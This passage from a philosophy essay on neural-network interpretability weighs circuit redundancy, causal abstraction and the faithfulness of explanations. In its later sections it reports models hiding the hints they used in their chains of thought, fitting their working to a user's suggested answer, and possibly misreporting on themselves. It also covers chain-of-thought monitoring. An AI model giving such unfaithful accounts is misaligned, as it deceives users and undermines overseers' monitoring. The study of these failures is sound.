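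The circuits may instead share a small core. Chen and colleagues repeated the search until they had 20 circuits for the task. Only 11 connections were in all 20, but those 11 alone were more than 90% accurate, and just three of them were 87% accurate. Chen and colleagues deny that the three are indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left it at least 99.8% accurate, although removing any two reduced its accuracy to about 31%. When they split the sentences into two kinds by the order of the names, they also found good circuits for each kind that used none of the three connections. Whether the core is necessary seems to depend on whether the explanation is of the model's performance on one kind of sentence or on both.

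Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Under certain assumptions, each connection contributes separately to the answer, and the contributions add up. A large model has so many sets of connections that some very different sets must have almost the same total. If this is why their circuits succeed, a realist can say that the model's answer depends on all the contributions together. A circuit that reaches the same total on its own would be enough to produce the answer, but it may not be what produced it.

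Stricter requirements also reduced the variety of circuits. When Chen and colleagues used another search method and required circuits only to get the answer right, the two least similar circuits shared 6% of their combined connections. When they required circuits to match the probabilities that the full model gives to every possible next word, the figure rose to 34%. Chen and colleagues see this increase as a side effect of the extra requirement. But a circuit that matches more of what the model does is a better candidate explanation, so a realist can take the result as some evidence that stricter tests remove rival explanations.

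### Twelve neurons at a time

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied groups of neurons in four small language models. He started from a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which a Qwen3 model answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but "Simba" if researchers remove a group of 18 neurons. Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons such a group needs and whether other neurons would work as well. For each question, he chose 12 neurons that seemed important and tested all 4,096 subsets of them.

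In one experiment by Yavuz, a model chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 of its neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the first 12 neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals, the preference hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question. The model relied on them, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular country.

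The two methods therefore suggest different explanations of the same neurons' role. These explanations don't contradict each other, since one method tests whether the model needs the neurons' usual activity and the other tests whether the answer depends on how that activity varies between questions. The result is a reason for caution when researchers test a circuit by setting everything outside the circuit to zero, as Chen and colleagues did, because this also removes signals that are the same for every input.

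Another experiment used questions with two steps, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the answer to the simpler question, here "Simba". Random neurons never had this effect. For the *Lion King* question, between four and eight of the 12 neurons were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the preference. Yavuz measured the preference by comparing the models' scores for the two answers and did not check whether the text they generated also changed.

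These subsets may be compatible explanations, because the neurons' effects roughly added up. Suppose an answer changes once the total push against it exceeds 5, and four neurons each supply a push of 3. Any two of them can change the answer, so there are pairs with no neuron in common, but all four push in the same direction. If the model is more confident and the threshold is 10, changing the answer takes all four. Yavuz found a similar pattern, with separate subsets in 13 of 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred its original answer, but in 4 of 13 where the preference was stronger. He chose the line between slight and stronger preferences after seeing some of the results, so the pattern still needs confirmation.

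### When the translation does the work

Redundancy can't account for every case in which several algorithms fit one network. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the alignment between an algorithm and a network can be as complex as we like. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different hidden states at every layer, so no information about the input disappears.
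- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, they proved that every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, as long as researchers use only values that some input can produce. Roughly, a complex enough alignment can recover the original input from the hidden state and compute what the algorithm would do with it. It can then map the result to a hidden state that makes the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer.

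The two-input network does not meet the second assumption, because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden state. This is why no alignment could make the explanation "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*" pass. If the two inputs had produced different hidden states, a complicated enough alignment might have done so.

The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues first used a task like the earlier puzzle with pairs of shapes. With simple linear alignments, the algorithms fitted the early layers of a trained network better than the last layer. With complex alignments, this difference disappeared, and one algorithm agreed with even an untrained network with random weights on more than 80% of swaps.

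They then tested Pythia language models on sentences like "Tom gave a book to". The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. With a complex alignment, the algorithm agreed perfectly with untrained models of every size. One model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the algorithm fitted it almost perfectly from the start.

A realist can't accept that an untrained model carries out an algorithm for a task it can't do, and so must attribute the apparent match to the alignment. An unrestricted alignment lets any algorithm describe almost any network, much as van Fraassen's unrestricted relevance relation lets anything explain anything. But Sutter and colleagues point out that allowing only linear alignments is also a problem, because there is evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways. They call this the *non-linear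 representation dilemma*, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex an alignment may be.

One of their experiments suggests a partial solution. An alignment agreed with the algorithm on far fewer swaps when they tested it on sentences with names that were not in its training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect alignment exists, but not that researchers can use limited data to learn one that works on new inputs. Researchers can therefore require an alignment to work on new inputs and to fail on untrained networks. These requirements would exclude many false explanations, though more than one explanation might remain.

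### Agreement between methods

If one method can mislead us, we can try several and trust what they agree on. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this agreement *explanatory robustness*. They require methods with the same goal to give the same explanation of the same output, and generally to give different explanations of different outputs. Methods that agree regardless of the output are probably agreeing for the wrong reason. For example, several kinds of *saliency map*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, look very similar for trained and untrained networks.

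Even methods that meet both requirements may all be wrong. If a bank's model rejects anyone with high debt or a low income, two methods that change one fact at a time will both give the result that neither mattered for an applicant who has both. Schuster and Boge therefore also require each method to be robust by itself, so that it explains similar cases similarly and different cases differently. They accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. The two methods could explain every such applicant's rejection in the same wrong way. Agreement between methods is good evidence that they are correct only if they are likely to make different mistakes.

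Methods that seem to disagree may answer different questions. Schuster and Boge, who are pluralists, mention that we can explain a rainbow by deriving it from the laws of optics or by following sunlight through raindrops. Both explanations can be correct. But if one method implies that income affected a loan decision and another implies that it didn't, their explanations conflict.

### Whether experiments can decide between rivals

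Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a single explanation. From a pragmatic point of view, several are acceptable if each helps us predict or control the network. They also compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations seem to describe different things but give the same predictions. If explanations of networks are like this, we can't choose between them by experiment.

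A realist can answer that if two explanations disagree about what some part of a network depends on, they predict different results for some intervention that researchers can carry out. If they agree about every possible intervention, including those on single units, they agree about every dependence in the network. Kim could then count them as one explanation, even if they use different words or levels of detail.

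This reply works only if each explanation specifies which units store its variables. Otherwise, a defender can always blame a failed prediction on the choice of units and look for a more complex alignment. The reply also requires that researchers can find an intervention that decides between the rivals. Two explanations of a language model may agree on every swap that researchers have time to run, and Méloux and colleagues cite evidence that many questions about a network's workings would take too much computation to answer. In that case the realist can still say that at most one of the rivals is correct, but may have no way to find out which, if either.

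## Explanations that miss the computation, and what they are good for

Researchers can sometimes show that an explanation is wrong even when they can't tell which of several explanations is correct. Some of the clearest cases are language models' explanations of their own answers, because researchers can compare these explanations with the computation that produced the answers.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

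In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke the model's activations down into features and followed each feature's influence on later ones. They found two parallel paths. One used the rough sizes of the numbers to produce a sum of about 92, and the other used their last digits, 6 and 9, to produce a sum ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

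When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it answered that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The arithmetic is correct, but neither path carries a 1. The researchers think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process.

They also found the feature for "6 plus 9" active outside arithmetic problems. In one citation, the model had to work out that volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960 came out in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the year changed to 1998. This confirms that the model uses the last-digit path, but it doesn't rule out the school method, which also predicts 1998 because both sums carry a 1. A more revealing test would swap in a feature for two numbers ending in 1. For 36 + 59, the school method would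 then give 82, because there would be nothing to carry. The two-path account predicts 92, which ends in 2 and is about the right size. Without such a test, the case against the model's explanation depends on the trace, and the researchers warn that their traces capture only part of what the model does.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other models represent numbers as points on a helix. A helix can record both the size of a number and a repeating property such as its last digit, just as a point on a spiral staircase has a height, which keeps increasing, and a direction, which repeats with every turn. These models seem to add by combining the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum, which again involves no carrying.

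The school method is still a good explanation in some respects. The number 95 follows from its premises, and a child could learn to add from it. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, distinguishes explanations that are *plausible*, meaning their audience finds them convincing, from those that are *truthful* about external facts and those that are *faithful* to the model. The school method is plausible, and truthful about arithmetic, but unfaithful to the model.

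In another of Anthropic's cases, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it can't calculate that cosine. The user said they had got 4, and the model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The trace showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's 4 to the 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's working changed to fit. The model's written working presents the cosine as the reason for the answer, although the answer determined the cosine, much as someone might derive a flagpole's height from its shadow. The model doesn't always work this way. When it needed the square root of 0.64, the trace showed it finding the square root of 64, and it reached the correct answer whatever the user had suggested.

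### Whether models mention the hints they use

Tracing a model's computation takes a lot of work, so most tests of what models write about themselves only change the prompt. These tests concern the *chain of thought*, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. *Reasoning models* are language models trained to solve problems by writing long chains of thought.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept the cases in which the cue changed the model's answer to D. Another language model then judged whether the chain of thought described this influence, which required more than repeating the cue.

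Explanations from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for a similar DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. The rates for reasoning models from Qwen and Google were 47% and 68%, and no ordinary model exceeded 13%. Some cues were almost never mentioned, even in the reasoning models' explanations, such as a user doubting an answer and asking "Are you sure?" In a few of the cases where the explanation left out the cue, the cue may not have caused the change, because models changed 1% to 5% of their answers without any cue. But the cues usually changed 10% to 30% of answers.

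Chua and Evans suspect that some training rewards explanations for looking good. They had GPT-4o score pairs of responses that reached the same answer, only one of which mentioned the cue's influence. GPT-4o gave higher scores to the responses that left it out. GPT-4o was only a stand-in for the systems that companies use to score responses in training, but the result suggests how a model could learn to give more convincing and less faithful explanations.

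Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. The chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

Young compares this with a 2025 test by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. He suggests that the figures differ because his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

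The choice of judge makes a large difference. For his main figures, Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the chain of thought depended on the hint to reach its answer. He also searched the texts for telltale phrases and sent only those with none to a panel of three other models. The table leaves out a sixth kind of hint, which reordered the options.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
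|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods also give different overall rates for the same model, such as 68.3% and 98.9% for Qwen3.5-27B. Of the hints in the table, the professor hint shows the widest gap, probably because a model can mention a professor's opinion and then argue for the answer on other grounds. Everything it writes about the professor may be true, but it hasn't written that it chose the answer *because* of the professor. The same is true of the referee who missed the tackle. A realist should therefore prefer the stricter judge, though nobody has shown that Claude Sonnet 4 always applies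 the standard correctly.

A user who sees only the final response may learn even less. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Most misleading cues don't change the answer. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* counts it as hidden unfaithfulness when a model keeps its correct answer and doesn't mention the cue. This seems too strict as a test of explanations. If the answer would have been the same without the cue, an explanation can leave the cue out, although someone monitoring the model might still want to know about it.

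Many researchers treat the chain of thought as an explanation anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, in one year, almost a quarter of papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret models. Among medical papers, the share was 38% (16 of 42).

### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

Unlike the account of 36 + 59, which the model gave after it had answered, a chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model reads the text as it writes. Researchers can test this by intervening on the text. Young cites earlier work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper to *Lie to Me*, mentions newer research in which models settled on an answer early and then kept writing out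 reasoning.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests whether models show their reasoning when they need to write it down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took maths problems that three models had failed in all ten attempts and gave them to the models again with a clue to each answer. A correct answer therefore showed that the model had used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others took several steps to work out. One was an email exchange that gave the answer as 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser.

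METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard for the model to use without writing out its reasoning. In only three did the chain of thought plausibly hide both the clue and the steps. This standard is relaxed, because a chain of thought passes if it either mentions the clue or shows every major step. Suppose the clue is 7 + 8 × 2, and a model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. Its chain of thought passes because it correctly shows that the answer came from adding 7 to 16, even though it is wrong about where the numbers came from. When METR required the chain of thought to acknowledge the clue, the models did not do so reliably, even with hard clues.

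METR also asked OpenAI's o3 to read chains of thought, without seeing the prompts, and decide whether the model had used a clue or solved the problem itself. It detected 99.3% of the cases with a clue and was right about 96.2% of the others. It did about as well when the clue was so easy that models often failed to mention it. A chain of thought can therefore be good evidence of what a model did without correctly explaining it, just as a falling barometer is good evidence of a storm. However, the models ignored many clues until METR added an unnatural prompt to make them use the clues, and METR was concerned that this prompt might also have made the models mention them more often.

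### Training models to report on themselves

Training a model to give accurate explanations may also improve them. Barez and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 and 2026 in which models trained this way reported more faithfully on their objectives, their behavioural tendencies and the changes that training had made to them. Models trained to disclose hidden objectives did so with high accuracy. Barez and colleagues conclude that some false self-reports may be due to current training methods and ways of questioning models, rather than to a fundamental limit on what a model can report.

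An accurate report of an objective does not describe the steps between a question and an answer. Researchers also need an independent way to check what a model reports. Barez and colleagues recommend interventions. If a model reports that a feature led to its answer, removing that feature should change the answer. They also recommend asking the same question in different words, because models sometimes give contradictory explanations when the wording changes. They regard self-reports as a good source of hypotheses but not as proof that a model has no hidden objective.

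On Kim's account, a self-report is correct if it describes the right dependence, whatever process produced it. But the process affects whether anyone should believe the report. A model that repeats what people usually write about addition could be right by luck, if it happened to add the way people do.

### Prediction and steering

Whether an unfaithful explanation is worth having depends on what people want it for. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman thinks the field never properly established what explanations are supposed to do, and that this is one reason popular methods later turned out to be misleading.

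Since late 2025, some interpretability researchers have argued that we should judge methods by their usefulness. Barez and colleagues call this approach *pragmatic interpretability*. Its supporters choose a task that stands in for a safety goal, such as detecting harmful requests, and measure how well a method performs on it. They often use *probes*, which are small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, and *steering vectors*, which are patterns that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Neither requires a complete account of how the model works.

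This standard has practical advantages, because a detailed analysis of a large model takes a lot of resources and is sometimes infeasible. A probe that detects harmful requests is useful whichever rival explanation of the model is correct. Applying the standard can also show which methods aren't worth using. Barez and colleagues report that giving a model instructions in its prompt often works better than intervening on its activations, so a steering vector is worth using only if it outperforms a well-written prompt.

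Supporters of *ambitious interpretability*, who want a complete account of a model's algorithms, reply that a method may work on the chosen task and fail elsewhere. In the two-input network, for example, the rule that the output is 1 whenever the inputs differ is correct when each input is 0 or 1. For inputs of 2 and 0, the rule still predicts 1, but *h1* is 2 and *h2* is 1, so the output is 0. Anyone who knew the equations could have predicted this. In a language model, an unfamiliar input might trigger dangerous behaviour that no test revealed.

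There is some evidence of failures like this. Barez and colleagues describe research suggesting that safety training often suppresses a harmful behaviour without removing what produces it, so later training on an unrelated task can bring the behaviour back. Ambitious interpretability hasn't solved the problem either. Most of its results come from small, controlled settings, and an account of a mechanism can fail on new inputs if the model uses a different mechanism for them.

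Usefulness can be evidence of a real dependence. If adding a pattern to a model's activations changes its output, then the output depends on those activations, though perhaps not in the way the researcher thinks. Suppose researchers find a steering vector that reduces false statements and call it "honesty". It might work by making the model more cautious. Both interpretations predict fewer false statements in most tests, but they differ when the honest answer is a bold one. The difference may not matter to someone who just wants fewer mistakes in routine work, but it would matter to someone who relied on the vector to make a model confess to something.

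### Reasons owed to people

When an automated system refuses someone parole or a loan, they may want to know whether the decision was justified. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that they can often learn this from an explanation that isn't faithful to the computation. The explanation has to be brief and predict the system's decisions accurately, and an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals can do both.

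Zerilli relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, in which we interpret something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We can predict a chess program's next move more easily by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules than by studying its code. Zerilli uses "belief" for whatever plays the same role in predicting a machine's behaviour as beliefs play in predicting a person's, without claiming that machines literally have beliefs.

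A network that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending can be described as having the goal of assigning a score and beliefs that include the facts about a prisoner and the generalisations it learned in training. One generalisation might be that anyone over 21 whose offence ranks above 8 out of 10 for seriousness is high-risk. Someone who knew the main generalisations could predict the scores and judge whether they were fair. A prisoner who learned that the network associated Hispanic heritage with criminality could challenge its decision without knowing anything about its hidden layers.

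Zerilli supports this by comparing machines with people. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know which considerations persuaded its members, and they don't ask for scans of the members' brains. He thinks we should normally hold a machine that takes over an official's job to the same standard. He also argues that brevity and accuracy are enough in their own right, because brevity allows the person to understand the decision and accurate prediction allows them to check that the factors in the explanation influenced it.

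But accurate prediction can't always show this. Zerilli considers a case like the dispute over COMPAS, in which an explanation cites race but the tool uses only correlated factors such as criminal history. He admits that the explanation is somewhat misleading, but still finds it valuable if it predicts the scores. It might alert people to discrimination. But it would mislead a prisoner who wanted a different score, because the tool has no entry for race, while correcting a mistake in the criminal record could change the score.

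The comparison with people is open to question too. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that human decisions are less opaque than those of AI systems, because giving reasons also helps to regulate what people do. For example, a parole officer who cites a prisoner's bad behaviour is under some pressure to treat the next badly behaved prisoner the same way. A separate program that explains a network's scores puts no such pressure on the network. Zerilli also assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives. This is reasonable for a risk-scoring network, but Barez and colleagues list strategic misreporting as one way a language model's self-reports could fail.

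Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, denies that these methods reveal a model's reasons. On one family of views, a reason explanation cites the states that led someone to act, and these states must involve an attitude about what counts in favour of the action. Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's states could involve such an attitude. On another family of views, a reason explanation shows why a decision looked good to the person who made it. The explainer must then be able to answer further questions about why something counted as a reason, and the decision-maker must have concerns we can recognise. Graff argues that black-box models and the methods for explaining them don't meet these conditions.

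Zerilli's example of the classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background illustrates the disagreement. He puts the explanation in the first person, as a belief that snow indicates a wolf, and points out that anyone can see this is a bad reason. If we asked why snow should count, LIME could not provide an answer. We could say that most of the wolves in the training images stood in snow, but this would explain what caused the classifier to use snow without explaining what made snow seem like a good reason. A language model could produce an answer, but the tests with hints give us grounds to doubt its accuracy.

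Graff thinks causal explanations describe the output of these methods better, and that talk of reasons may lead users to rely on them too much. Zerilli can accept much of this, because he allows that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs and goals would work just as well if it were brief and predictive. "The classifier responds to snow" is enough to show that its decision was unjustified. A realist would also value this explanation because anyone with the classifier can test it by removing the snow.

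A person may need something other than an explanation. In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. A prisoner with a mistake in their record mainly needs someone to correct it.

### What is true of a model and what is true of the world

Zerilli accepts that some decisions call for a deeper explanation. In one of his examples, a system finds that patients with pneumonia are more likely to recover if they have asthma, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. A dependence inside the system would make it true that "the system predicts recovery because the patient has asthma." That claim can be true even though it is false that "asthma makes people more resistant to pneumonia," which would need a dependence in the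 human body to make it true. If a hospital relied on the system and treated asthmatic patients less aggressively, it would remove the cause of their better recovery.

Oh and Jin explain why better models and more faithful explanations don't show how the world produces the outcomes being predicted. Scientists judge a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison examines the process that produces the outcomes. This applies to circuits as much as to LIME, because the extra detail in a circuit is still about the network.

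Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest how something might work even if it misses the computation. But they think the suggestion is worth taking seriously only if it has outside support, such as a connection with existing theory or a way of testing it.

Two years earlier, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) had been more optimistic. Oh argued that critics judge post-hoc explanations by how well they describe a model, whereas scientists often want to understand a phenomenon. He drew on Juan Durán's view that a reliable process can justify a belief even if nobody can follow every step. On this view, testing, expert assessment and a good record can justify scientists' trust in explanation methods. The results can be approximate, as long as scientists acknowledge their limits and check them against evidence.

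The later paper accepts Durán's view for predictions but not for claims about mechanisms. A model that has forecast recovery accurately for years gives doctors a reason to believe its next forecast, but its record is not evidence about whether asthma protects the lungs. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both require scientists to test any hypothesis they draw from an explanation. But if a trial later confirms the hypothesis, the trial justifies the scientific claim, and the explanation was a source of knowledge only in the sense that it gave scientists the idea.

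An explanation doesn't have to be faithful to do that. Suppose a method wrongly reported that the wolf classifier relied on leg length. Wolves do tend to have longer legs than huskies, so a biologist could still learn something by following it up. Faithful explanations are still likely to be the better source of ideas, because a feature that a reliable model uses is probably at least correlated with the outcome, as asthma was with recovery. A feature that the method reported by mistake may not be.

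Gim, in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, argues that many methods make a model's computation more visible but leave it largely unclear what the model has learned. Gim thinks strong trust based on explanations requires access to the learned structures that produce the output, not just reliable predictions. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, defends a less demanding standard, on which explainable AI can give scientists reasons they can state publicly for an opaque system's output, even though they may remain uncertain about what caused it. Some uncertainty is unavoidable in all empirical science, he argues, because any inference from observed cases to new ones can be wrong. This is a good defence of relying on a well-tested forecast, but it gives less support to a claim about mechanisms, because scientists can reduce their uncertainty about asthma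 by studying patients but not by studying the model further.
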